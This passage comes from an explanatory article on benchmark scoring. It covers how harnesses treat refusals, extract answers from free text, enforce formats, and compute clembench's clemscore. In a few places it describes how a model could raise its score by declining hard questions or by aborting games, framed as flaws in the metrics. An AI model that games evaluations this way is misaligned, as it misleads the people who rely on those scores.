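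A wrong guess doesn't directly lower the score either. The best strategy under these rules would be to guess on every turn and then ignore the guess, but models seem unable to ignore their guesses, judging by the low scores after early attempts described in the opening section.

Under these rules, asking a good question also does little to raise a model's score. The model usually gets the next piece whether it asks for it, refuses or guesses wrongly, so the score is a poor measure of how well it finds out what a user wants.

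A fairer comparison would allow the same number of attempts in both conditions. Each task has ten single-turn runs, so a researcher could take the best score from as many of those runs as the conversation had attempts. This could only raise the single-turn score and widen the gap.

### How many turns contain an answer

The effect of these rules depends on how often models answer. On four of Laban and Hayashi's six tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. This always happens with captions and summaries, because the model has to produce an updated version every turn and the harness counts every reply as an attempt. The timing varied much only in mathematics and Python. Models could have waited on database queries and tool commands but usually didn't, and these two tasks had the largest relative losses. That fits the idea that early answers do harm, although the tasks also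 differ in other ways.

Models held back much more in the version by Handa and Azad. They split 750 questions that require combining several facts, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and eight search settings, one of which supplied no passages. When the search system used all the user's messages so far, the replies divided as follows:

| Class | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Answer attempt | 44.2% |
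| Clarification | 40.7% |
| Discussion | 9.0% |
| Refusal, interrogation, hedging or missing | 6.1% |

At that rate, a four-turn conversation contains about 1.8 attempts. The shares hardly changed when the search used only the latest message. A harness that marked every turn without an answer as wrong would have failed more than half of all turns, most of them clarifying questions.

Handa and Azad give each attempt an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attempt's words that appear in the stored answer) and recall (the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the attempt). A conversation gets the score of its best attempt, or zero if it has none. With search, scores fell by 11.7% on average when the question came in pieces. The drop in the original test was 39%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ.

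Repeated attempts make it hard to isolate the cause of this fall. With BM25, a keyword-based search method, models scored 5.2 points higher when given one piece at a time than when given all the pieces at once. Handa and Azad attribute this to repeated searches, which can find passages that a single search misses. But the models also got more chances to answer, and the comparison doesn't separate the two advantages.

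The runs without search remove one of them. The average F1 score was 23.0 for the original question, 20.5 for all the pieces at once and 19.0 for one piece at a time. Extra attempts therefore didn't make up for the difficulty of the conversation. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 11.1 with one piece at a time and 10.6 with the original question. Extra attempts may have helped it, though a difference of half a point could also be due to chance.

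### Models that learn to wait

If early answers cause much of the loss, a model that waits should do better under the same rules. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters to wait. They first fine-tuned each model on conversations in which it postpones its answer or asks for a missing detail until the last piece of information arrives. This made the models keep postponing even when they already had enough information.

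The second stage corrected this by using the original version of each model as its teacher. It trained the model to bring its word-by-word predictions on the last turn of the conversation closer to those the original made when it received all the pieces in one prompt.

Before training, the models lost at least 31% of their mathematics score when a problem came in pieces. After training, they reached 92% to 100% of their original single-turn score and used up to 33% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from behaviour rather than a lack of ability. This is convincing for mathematics because the models did not learn how to solve the problems from a stronger model. The score in this test therefore depends heavily on when a model attempts an answer.

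The training may also suit the test unusually well. The simulated user always reveals everything in the end, so a model can safely wait. With a real user who has forgotten to mention something, a model that waits would be less useful than one that asks. Chen and colleagues train their models to ask for specific details, but the score doesn't show how well the models do this.

### Zero, credit or a separate rate

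When a conversation ends without an answer, the harness can give zero, give credit or count the refusal separately. Zero is reasonable if the model had everything it needed, and credit is reasonable if the question had no answer, so applying the same rule to both cases causes problems.

Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a scoring problem with LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions that can be answered from the conversations and 446 adversarial ones, for which a refusal is correct. Eywa is a memory system that searches past conversations and passes what it finds to a model. A scorer in Joshi's harness, modelled on LoCoMo's official one, can credit a refusal if the exact text of the stored answer doesn't appear in the retrieved passages.

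Suppose the question is when Mia got her dog, and the stored answer is "12 May". In the conversation, Mia said that her birthday is on 11 May and that the dog arrived the next day. A model could work out the date from the passages, but they don't contain "12 May", so it could get credit for saying the information is missing. Taken literally, the rule would also give full marks to a system that retrieved nothing and refused every question, because empty passages never contain the answer.

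Joshi's remedy is a refusal-aware F1 score:

RA-F1 = F1(reply, stored answer), if the model answers

RA-F1 = 0, if the model refuses

The formula as written gives zero for every refusal, but Joshi intends it for answerable questions and accepts that refusals are correct on the adversarial ones. The harness therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of question and detect refusals reliably. For example, a detector triggered by "I'm not certain" would give zero to "I'm not certain, but I think it was 12 May", even when that date is correct.

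Joshi also recommends reporting refusal rates alongside accuracy. Models that behave very differently can have the same average accuracy over answerable and unanswerable questions. With correct scoring, a model that refused every question would get 446 of the 1,986 right, or 22%. A model that answered every question and got 446 of the answerable ones right would have the same accuracy, but its refusal rate would be 0% instead of 100%.

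A refusal rate also depends on the harness, because its prompt can encourage refusals. Eywa can instruct the model to answer only from direct evidence, to accept clear implications or to reason more freely. Joshi notes that a strong model may refuse under the strict instruction even when the passages contain enough evidence to answer.

### Refusal rates by language

*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports refusals separately. It tests single replies, not conversations, and counts a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and provides no substantive information. "I can't give medical advice, but this rash usually clears up within a week" would not count. The table gives refusal rates for open-ended questions, with 400 replies per model and language:

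| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Portuguese | 0% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Japanese | 0% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thai | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Swahili | 1.50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 2.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine languages | 0.44% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0% |

GPT-4o refused 16 times, an overall rate of 0.44%. Eight of the refusals were in Zulu, six were in Swahili and none were in English. The difference between Zulu and English is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Zulu and Swahili could be.

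Refusals this rare hardly affect an average. Replies are scored from 1 to 5, so if 2% of them fell from the highest score to the lowest, the average would drop by 0.08 points. Refusals at this rate could therefore explain little of a drop as large as the 1.26 points that ten models lost on average between English and Zulu, though GPT-4o wasn't one of the ten.

The strict definition of refusal leaves out other replies that are of little use to the reader, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that nearly everyone got a usable answer. In Zulu, for example, 30.9% of the ten models' replies were in the wrong language or a mix of languages.

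### Failure or missing evidence

One argument for counting a refusal as a failure is that the user asked an answerable question and got no answer. Joshi makes this argument for memory systems, whose purpose is to supply the answer. Another is that leaving refusals out of the score lets a model improve it by declining hard questions. A third is that recognising when the available information is sufficient is part of the skill. A model that still asks for details after the fifth snowball piece has misjudged the problem, even if it could do the arithmetic.

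However, a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. *HealMed* warns that differences in refusal rates may reflect providers' policies and shouldn't be read as differences in capability alone. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as the persuasion tests described in the opening section, where a low score may reflect a model's safeguards and someone who removes them could get a very different result.

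Treating refusals as missing evidence doesn't justify dropping them and averaging the rest. Models may refuse more often on hard or sensitive questions, so the questions they answer may not be a random sample. The evidence supports a range for the model's ability, from its score with every refusal counted as wrong to its score with every refusal counted as right. For pass-or-fail questions, the range is as wide as the refusal rate. A range of 2% makes little difference to most comparisons, but at 30%, two models would have to be far apart before anyone could rank them by ability.

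Scoring a refusal as zero is therefore right if the score is meant to show how often users get a correct answer, whatever the reason for the refusal. It gives only a lower bound on what the model is able to do.

Whether a refusal is correct also depends on when the model gives it. "I don't have enough information" is correct after the first piece of the snowball problem but wrong after the fifth. The harness already tracks which pieces the user has revealed, so it could report the two cases separately. It would also need a record of which pieces are essential, since a model has enough information to answer if the only missing piece is the one about Jay's sister.

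## Extracting the answer from free text

Once a harness has classified a reply as an answer attempt, it has to find the answer in the text. Models usually show their working, repeat numbers from the question and state a result, which they often check afterwards, so a program has to decide which number is the final answer.

### Markers, patterns, fallbacks and judges

Most harnesses begin in the prompt by asking for a marker. The worked solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer, as in `#### 5`. Other tests ask for a box or a closing line such as "The answer is C". The harness can then find the answer in several ways:

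- A strict pattern accepts an answer only at the marker. A reply without the marker has no answer and usually fails.
- A fallback takes over when the marker is missing. It is often the last number in the reply, or the last option letter.
- A judge reads the whole reply and either copies out the answer or decides whether it matches the stored one.

The harness usually also normalises what it finds, so that "$18", "18.0" and "18" count as the same answer.

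Suppose the tested model replies to the snowball problem: "Eight melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour. The answer is 60 divided by 12. `#### 5` To check, 60 = 5 × 12." Three reasonable rules give three results:

| Rule | Extracted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number after `####` | 5 | Correct |
| Number after "The answer is" | 60 | Wrong |
| Last number in the reply | 12 | Wrong |

The strict rule does best here only because the model used the marker. If the reply had ended "so he needs 5 hours" instead, the strict rule would have found nothing, while the last-number rule would have extracted the correct answer.

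### Strict and flexible filters

The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that can apply several extraction rules to the same replies. Its documentation calls each processing step a filter, but these filters transform replies, for instance by searching them with a regex, and don't drop them from the data. Filters run in order, each on the output of the one before, and each sequence of filters gets its own row in the results. The documentation page *Concepts & Architecture* gives the overall order as filter, score, reduce and aggregate. "Reduce" means combining repeated replies to the same question, for example by majority vote.

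The page on *scoring and metrics* has an example with two sequences. "Strict-match" searches for "The answer is" followed by digits and compares those digits with the stored answer. "Flexible-match" compares the whole reply with the stored answer, ignoring only capitalization. If the stored answer is 5, the reply "5" passes only flexible-match, and "The answer is 5" passes only strict-match. The example explains the syntax and isn't a recommended way to score mathematics, but it shows that a rule called flexible may reject replies that the strict one accepts.

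XTuner, a toolkit for training models, uses the same labels differently. In its GSM8K scorer, "strict" means the number after `####` and "flexible" means the last number. To save time, the scorer searches only the last 300 characters of a long reply, so a model that gives the marked answer and then writes a long check can fail under both rules. A paper that reports a "flexible" score therefore also needs to state the rule.

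Evaluators must also choose how to compare the extracted text with the stored answer. An example in EleutherAI's documentation on *custom metrics and filters* converts both to numbers and allows a difference of 0.01, so "5" and "5.0" match. Anything it can't convert scores zero, which would include "17,500" unless an earlier step had removed the comma.

### One set of replies, three scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the rule matters on real replies. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once. Verma then froze the replies and scored the identical text with three extractors:

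| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrase or equals sign first, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule looks for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, and uses the last number only if it finds none of them. It marked 472 fewer replies correct than the best-scoring rule, which always uses the last number. The extra patterns lowered the score by matching intermediate steps, much as "The answer is 60 divided by 12" makes the phrase rule extract the wrong number in the snowball example.

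The first two rules differ by only 2.5 points, but that is enough to reorder models with similar scores. Verma found that some replies continued after the marker or gave a later final value, which the last-number rule recovered. However, 90.37% is not necessarily the true accuracy, because a last-number rule can also credit a wrong solution that happens to end with the right number, and the experiment had no hand-labelled answers to compare with. Verma recommends checking an extractor before use against hand-labelled examples that include units, intermediate numbers and more than one boxed answer.

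Two other runs in the same book, with the same model, problems and token limit, scored about 92% on the measure labelled "strict". That is four points higher than the strict score here, presumably because the prompt or the exact rule differed.

These were single replies, but in a feedback test that stops at the first success, every attempt is another chance for a rule to accept a wrong answer. If the rule accepts 1% of wrong attempts and these errors are independent, a model that never solves the problem still passes nearly 10% of ten-attempt episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

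### When the last option mentioned wins

A similar fallback for multiple-choice questions caused a much larger error in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026). They fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and asked for a line reading "The answer is" followed by a letter. Their scorer gave that line no priority and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply.

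Suppose the snowball problem had four options, with 5 hours as C and 6 hours as D. If a model replied, "The answer is C. A and B are too short, and after D he would have 72," the scorer would record D.

On one set of questions, this rule gave a fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points over its base model. The gain disappeared when the scorer searched for the requested line first. It had looked secure because it was 18 standard errors from zero, but a standard error accounts only for chance in which questions the test includes, not for a scorer that keeps making the same mistake.

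The bias consistently worked against long replies. A short reply usually names only one option, which the rule reads correctly, but a long reply that goes on to reject the alternatives tends to end on a wrong letter. A long reply can benefit only when the model chose wrongly and then mentioned the right option last. For example, a model that is right on 80% of four-option questions and always ends by dismissing one of the other three options at random would score about 7%, because it loses credit for all its correct answers and gains credit for a third of its wrong ones.

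Fine-tuning can change how much a model writes. On a 1,000-question set, the Qwen base model wrote a median of 1,010 words of reasoning per question, while one of its fine-tuned versions wrote 150. When fine-tuning shortens a model's reasoning this much, the rule can lower its score less than the base model's.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later found a second fault in their scorer. In Greek, seventeen thousand five hundred is written 17.500 and three and a half is written 3,5. The scorer removed commas and treated the full stop as a decimal point, so it parsed these as 17.5 and 35. Only five of 1,100 mathematics answers failed for this reason, but the fault penalised models for writing numbers correctly in Greek, and tests in English would never have revealed it.

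### Avoiding free text

Extraction is almost trivial when the prompt asks for only a letter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with 300 commonsense questions after all 12 of their fine-tuned models had scored below the base, with a deficit of 3.0 points. With letter-only answers, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points. That lead is only about five questions, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning helped, but it undermines the claim that the models had lost commonsense knowledge.

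The same request for a one-letter reply lowered the base model's score on a logic test to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. A model that has to reply with one letter can't work through the problem in writing first, so a format that makes answers easier to extract also changes what the test measures.

A harness can also ignore the text and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. This works only if the answer letter belongs at the position where the harness reads the probabilities. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got 77.2% by extracting letters from written replies and 75.8% from probabilities with a plain prompt. With a chat template, the wrapper that formats messages for a chat model, the probabilities at the first position gave 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between written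 replies and first-position probabilities with a chat template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction.

### Light parsing in a linguistics olympiad

The International Linguistics Olympiad asks school students to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave the Olympiad's unpublished 2026 problems to language models. Most tasks require a list of answers, which the scorer compares with the key position by position. A missing line shifts all the later answers, so the scorer can mark a whole list wrong even if most of it is right.

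The automatic score combines exact matches with chrF, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sequences of letters:

score = √(exact match × chrF)

Sánchez and colleagues scored the replies as written and again after a parser had made repairs such as stripping formatting marks, removing item labels and splitting a list written on one line.

| Model | As written | After parsing |
|---|---|---|
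| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 |

The parser changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, and Gemini replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in second place. This mattered because the organisers sent the answers of the two top-scoring frontier models, including Gemini, to the olympiad's own jury. Gemini's marks were equivalent to a silver medal.

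Sánchez and colleagues write that parsing never lowers a score, though their table shows one negligible exception, a loss of 0.1 points for Gemma. The jury's marks give the parsed scores some support. The jury gave Claude 79.5 out of 100 and Gemini 60.5, both closer to the parsed scores than to the original ones. This comparison is rough because the jury also marked explanations. For three weaker systems, the parsed scores were 12 to 14 points above the jury's.

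Claude's exact-match average rose by 15.3 points with the parser, although its replies already matched the expected line format on 13 of the 14 tasks. The parser fixed the line format on the remaining task, but one task can add at most about 8 points to the average. Much of the gain must therefore have come from repairs within the lines, such as removing labels. A format check that only counts lines would have missed the need for these repairs.

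### A missing box in Korean

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks sorted by subject and skill. The paper ranks 15 open-weight models in English and Korean. The prompts in both languages ask for the final answer in `\boxed{}`. For Gemma-3-4B-It, extraction failed on 97.99% of the Korean replies and 13.33% of the English ones. The harness counted these failures as wrong answers.

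The 97.99% is the share of Korean replies that had no box, so it includes replies that stated an answer in another form. The researchers then improved their Korean patterns and rescored every model. In one of their tables, Gemma's failure rate after the change is 1.14%. In another, which sorts the replies by how the answer was found, 43.4% have neither a box nor a recognisable answer. The tables may describe different versions of the extractor, but the improvement is large in both.

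The paper's larger claim is that models rank differently in Korean and English, and the rescoring is good evidence that bad extraction did not produce that difference. The Korean rankings before and after rescoring correlated at 0.99 overall and at 0.98 or more in every dimension. The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two.

The rank correlation can be high even if extraction distorts some models' scores. Among 15 models, it is still 0.99 if one model moves up two places and the rest keep their order. Most of the change came from Gemma, whose score would have badly misled anyone choosing a small model for Korean users.

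### Judges as extractors

A judge model can recognise answers in forms that no pattern was written to match. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) needs one because it asks models to translate sentences into logical formulas, decide which conclusions follow from given premises, and build counterexamples to invalid arguments. GPT-4o only copies the answer out of each reply and tidies its notation, and separate programs check whether the answer is correct.

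Rabern and colleagues examined 100 extractions. GPT-4o compared each one with the original reply and flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person then read those five and ten of the others. Of the five flagged extractions, one was a clear error: the tested model had revised part of its answer midway, and the extractor kept the old version. In another, the extractor had copied a malformed formula correctly but did not repair it. The other three came from replies that contradicted themselves, and the reviewer accepted the extractor's reading.

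Rabern and colleagues conclude that extraction was 98% to 99% accurate. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because GPT-4o checked its own work and people read only 15 of the 100 cases. Finding no errors in ten unflagged cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 25% among unflagged cases. The true rate is probably far lower, but checking all 100 by hand would have shown how many extractions were wrong.

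Judges are riskier when they also decide whether an answer is right. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali and tested ten open models in both languages. Their strict scorer accepts a reply only if it begins with the correct answer. Their judge compares the reply's meaning with the stored answer. The format error rate is the share of replies that don't begin with any valid answer.

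| Model and language | Strict score | Judge's score | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, English | 45.8% | 93.5% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, Bengali | 63.8% | 87.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, English | 89.5% | 85.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bengali | 59.9% | 76.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B, English | 17.0% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Bengali | 11.2% | 32.8% | 72.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 18 points higher in Bengali than in English under strict scoring, but about 6 points lower under the judge's scoring. The model often writes its reasoning before its answer, which broke the format more often in English in this test. Qwen does worse in Bengali under both methods, but the gap is more than three times as large under strict scoring.

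On the English version of HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, seven models scored between 58% and 91% by the strict rule but 35% to 42% by the judge. Five of them made almost no format errors. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge did not accept a bare option label as equivalent to the option's text. If so, it was biased against short replies, the opposite of the last-mention scorer's bias. A judge that only copies out the chosen option, as in *LogicSkills*, would be less likely to make this mistake.

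### Whether format belongs to the ability

There are good reasons to count a badly formatted answer as wrong. The prompt asked for a format, and following instructions is part of being useful. If another program reads only the box, it will miss an answer outside it. The BenchHub researchers add that a model which uses the box in English but not in Korean has a real weakness in Korean. In the GSM8K scorer of Oumi, another training toolkit, a comment on the strict rule notes that it "also tests the formatting of the model". Some dialogue games go further and end when the model breaks the format.

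The main objection to counting format errors against a model is that the score is usually labelled as something else, such as mathematics or linguistic reasoning, and readers will take it as evidence of that ability. The format is also the tester's arbitrary choice, and in the olympiad a short parser recovered answers that the raw score had missed. The olympiad score was so sensitive to the surrounding code that it was a poor measure of the model. The best competition entry scored 19.8 with the same underlying model that gave the organisers' baseline 9.4, and Sánchez and colleagues attribute the gain to decoding settings and output handling.

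Format compliance can also change while ability stays much the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed. The three versions omitted the requested answer line on 3%, 10% and 41% of questions, and scored 76.4%, 76.2% and 68.7%. In another of their models, further training that rewarded correct, properly formatted answers cut omissions from 24% to 2.5%.

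Whether to count format errors as failures depends on what the score is for. A company whose software reads a fixed field should count them. A researcher comparing a model's mathematics in two languages should recover every clearly stated answer, because otherwise the comparison partly measures which language disrupts the format more. Neither purpose requires credit for a reply that has no answer in any form, and nearly all the remaining Korean failures that the researchers read had none.

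### Reporting format failure as its own number

A harness can serve both purposes by splitting the score into two parts:

accuracy = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy among those replies

Rabern and colleagues' results show why this helps. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on translating sentences into logic and building counterexamples, then tested whether it had become better at judging arguments. Its score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because fewer replies chose any conclusion. That share fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among the replies that did choose one slipped only from 37.7% to 35.0%. Taken alone, the overall score would have suggested a serious loss of reasoning ability. The model had carried over the style of its training tasks and often wrote long derivations that never reached an answer.

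Kirouane and Petrocheilos report accuracy alongside "fallback %", the share of replies without the requested line. Their fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for its base model. Among replies in the requested format, the scores were almost equal, at 95.8% and 96.0%. On commonsense questions, the gap shrank only from 6.6 to 4.0 points, which suggests that format explains less of that loss.

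As with refusals, though, excluding off-format replies can inflate the score of a model that breaks format mostly on hard problems. In mathematics, 18.2% of the fine-tuned model's replies had format errors, compared with 3.3% of the base model's, so the two conditional scores cover different questions. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that both answered in the required format.

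Reporting the format error rate separately also helps readers see when the extraction rule needs closer attention. In Bhowmik and colleagues' study, the strict scorer's and the judge's estimates of the language gap differed by at most 5 points for models with format error rates below 5% in both languages, and by 9 to 24 points for models above 10% in either language. These thresholds come from only ten models, but they are a reasonable guide to when to read some of the failed replies before trusting the score.

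## Enforcing the format during the conversation

If researchers find a fault in an extractor after a test has finished, they can fix it and rescore the saved replies, but only if the rest of the conversation didn't depend on what the extractor found. In the word game Wordle, a player guesses a five-letter word and then learns which of its letters are right. If the harness can't find the guess, it can't give this feedback and the game can't continue. A better extractor might later find the guess in the saved reply, but researchers still couldn't tell how the rest of the game would have gone. The harness therefore has to accept the reply, repair it, ask for another or end the game as soon as the reply arrives.

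### The game master in clembench

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of dialogue games in which a language model usually plays every role. A program called the game master prompts each player, checks the form of every reply and passes on only the part that belongs to the game. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using it or three related words, and the other has three guesses. The description must begin with "CLUE:" and the guess with "GUESS:", and the game master rejects even slight variations. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that this is strict but prefer it to a parser that interprets the content of a reply.

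Some games allow re-prompts, which are further requests after an invalid reply. In a version of Wordle with the clue "display", GPT-4 guessed "screen", which has six letters. The game master asked for a five-letter word, and GPT-4 replied "panel". If a player uses up its re-prompts without making a valid move, the game master aborts the game.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's growth from 250 game instances to 817 in its text version. The benchmark still uses the prefixes and the game master. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) gives a recent example of an aborted Wordle game. The target was "grind", and the model had learned from its guess "crane" that the r and the n were in the right places. It stated this correctly but then guessed "ringer", and the game master ended the game because the word has six letters. A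 re-prompt could have fixed the length, but the guess also contradicted the feedback, because it moved the n and reused the e, which had been ruled out.

Aborts also cover rules unrelated to format. If a Taboo player uses a forbidden word, the game counts as aborted even though the clue is readable. The abort rate therefore measures rule-following in general.

### Share played, quality and clemscore

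Each episode ends as aborted, lost or won. From these results, clembench calculates two figures for each game:

- The share played is the percentage of episodes that were not aborted.
- Quality is the average task score, from 0 to 100, over the played episodes only. In Taboo, a correct first guess scores 100, a second 50 and a third 33, and a loss scores 0.

The overall score, called clemscore, multiplies the averages of these figures over all games:

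clemscore = (average share played / 100) × average quality

*First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026) measured a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, before training it. Its average share played was 28.57% and its average quality was 41.70, so its score was 0.2857 × 41.70 = 11.91. With no aborts and the same quality, it would have scored 41.70, though its quality might have differed in the games it couldn't finish.

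Models can rank differently on the two parts. In the 2023 results, GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of its drawing games, in which one player tells another how to fill in a grid, and GPT-4 completed 77.5%. GPT-4 often ran several turns together in one reply. In the games they completed, however, GPT-4 scored 89 for quality and GPT-3.5 scored 60.

Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (*clembench2024*, 2024) found a similar split between languages in a picture-identification game. GPT-4's share played was 100% in English and 73% in Chinese, but its quality was similar in both (87 and 89). Llama 3 8B completed every game in English and none in Turkish. Beyer and colleagues also played several of the games themselves and never broke the format, although they knew the rules unusually well.

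They corrected some of the parsing and scoring rules after the first version, and warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. The same version of GPT-4 scored 60.9 in November 2023 and 51.1 in May 2024. The game instances had also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the rule changes.

### A product of averages

Multiplying two averages is not the same as averaging the products for each game. Suppose a model plays two games:

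| | Share played | Quality | Share played × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Game B | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Average | 55% | 60 | 15 |

The clemscore is 0.55 × 60 = 33. The average of the products is 15, the same score the model would get if every aborted episode counted as zero. The clemscore is more than twice as high because game B's perfect quality counts in full, although it comes from only a tenth of that game's episodes.

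With the share played written as a fraction, the relation is

average of products = product of averages + covariance of share played and quality

The covariance measures whether the two figures rise and fall together across games. Here it is −18, because the model does best in the game it rarely finishes. If a model did best in the games it usually finishes, its clemscore would be the lower of the two.

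### Games that a model never plays

A model that aborts every episode of a game has no quality score for that game. Li's formula counts the game as zero in the average share played and leaves it out of the average quality. The formula in the 2023 paper appears to divide both sums by the number of games, but the paper's published scores follow Li's rule. Falcon 40B completed one episode in each of two Wordle variants, with qualities of 50 and 100, and none in the other five games. Its average quality was therefore 75, higher than GPT-4's 62. Its average share played was 0.95%, and multiplying the two averages gives the published score of 0.71. Counting the five unplayed games as zero quality would have given 0.20.

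Leaving these games out is a sensible way to avoid penalising the same abort in both averages, but it can make losing a game worse for a model's score than never completing it. If a model always completes game A with quality 50 and never completes game B, its score is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If it then learns to complete a tenth of its episodes of B but loses them all, its score falls to 0.55 × 25 = 13.75. In general, if a model loses every episode it completes of a game, aborting all of them would raise its score when the share of episodes it completes in that game is below its average share across the games it completes at least once.

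Li's model scored 41.17 on a hidden test of 21 tasks, some of them ordinary benchmarks. In one Wordle variant, its share played was 3.33% and its quality was 100, which implies that it completed only one of 30 episodes and won it. Losing that episode would have lowered the total score to about 37.2, and breaking the format would have lowered it to about 39.0. If the total were instead the average of each task's share played multiplied by its quality, either outcome would have lowered it by less than 0.2 points.

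The other case comes from training. At one stage, the model completed two of three Wordle episodes and lost both. After the next stage, it completed none, but its score over all 14 games rose from 43.85 to 46.83. Failing to complete those two episodes would by itself have raised the score by 0.7 to 1 point, so up to a third of the apparent improvement may have come from new aborts.

### How small failure rates add up

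An abort rule makes long games much harder to complete than short ones. If a model follows the format in a share *c* of its replies, and failures are independent, the share of games with *T* replies that it completes is

cᵀ

A model that follows the format in 98% of its replies completes 0.98²⁰ = 67% of games that require 20 replies. In a two-player game, both players' replies count, so ten rounds are enough to reach 20 replies.

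Allowing one retry per turn almost removes the problem if retries also fail independently. Both attempts then fail on only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of turns, and the model completes 0.9996²⁰ = 99% of games. Two benchmarks with identical games could therefore report completion rates of 67% and 99% for the same model because only one allows a retry.

In practice, failures are often not independent. A model might misunderstand the instructions in 2% of its games and fail on every turn of those games but follow the format in the rest. It would complete 98% of games without retries, and retries wouldn't raise that figure. An average compliance rate per turn doesn't distinguish this model from one that occasionally slips.

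Retries can also repeat the original mistake. Chalamalasetti and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then usually produces the same reply, so a useful retry has to change the prompt. In a game about travel bookings, adding a general sentence such as "Please answer this question carefully" sometimes made a model use the right tag.

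*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested what happens when a harness leaves a rejected move in the conversation. It covered eight small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) and three board or puzzle games. Leaving the move in lowered the probability of moves that a model had been likely to play, but the model still repeated 38% of them. Telling models not to repeat a failed move had no effect. Models repeated moves even more often when they retried without any record of the failure. Describing the failure without naming the move helped on average, though not for every model.

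If 38% of retries failed, the model in the example above would complete about 86% of its 20-turn games rather than 99%. This is only an illustration, because Gumaan studied illegal and losing moves, not missing prefixes, and larger models may recover more often. A retry can also fail in a new way, which would lower the completion rate further.

### Training for playability and for quality

The LM Playschool Challenge, a 2026 competition, provides better evidence of how separate the two parts of clemscore are. The organisers let participants train any model in any way and measured its improvement on hidden games. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) describes the training environment they supplied, which runs the clembench games and turns their results into training feedback. Two papers from August 2026 used this environment to train the same model, Qwen3.5-2B.

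Huq and Madhyastha first trained the model to imitate complete transcripts of successful games. They then trained it on single turns from those games, giving more weight to short, clean replies. In the last version, they replaced this second stage with training on a smaller set of turns, to which a larger model had contributed ratings and examples of badly formatted replies to correct.

| Training | Average share played | Average quality | clemscore |
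|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.57% | 41.70 | 11.91 |
| Complete successful games | 85.60% | 53.46 | 45.76 |
| Single turns | 83.77% | 63.65 | 53.32 |
| Single turns with help from a larger model | 83.30% | 68.57 | 57.12 |

The first stage mainly taught the model to finish games. The higher share of games played would have brought the score to 35.7 even with no change in quality. The later training hardly changed the share played but raised quality by 15 points. Huq and Madhyastha conclude that a model learns to take part from training on whole games, while training on single turns teaches it to decide well. The results are consistent with this, but each comes from one training run. The first stage's gain in quality is also hard to interpret, because the trained model's average covers games that the untrained model may never have finished.

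They chose among versions using the same public games that produced the 57.12 score. In the official final evaluation, the model scored 46.66 on a larger public set, still 36 points above the untrained model.

Li also started with successful games, which raised the average share played from 31% to 84% and quality from 42 to 52. The later stages concentrated on Wordle. Li took valid replies and made faulty copies, for instance by repeating the last guess or shortening the word, then trained the model to prefer the originals. The official results separate the two parts:

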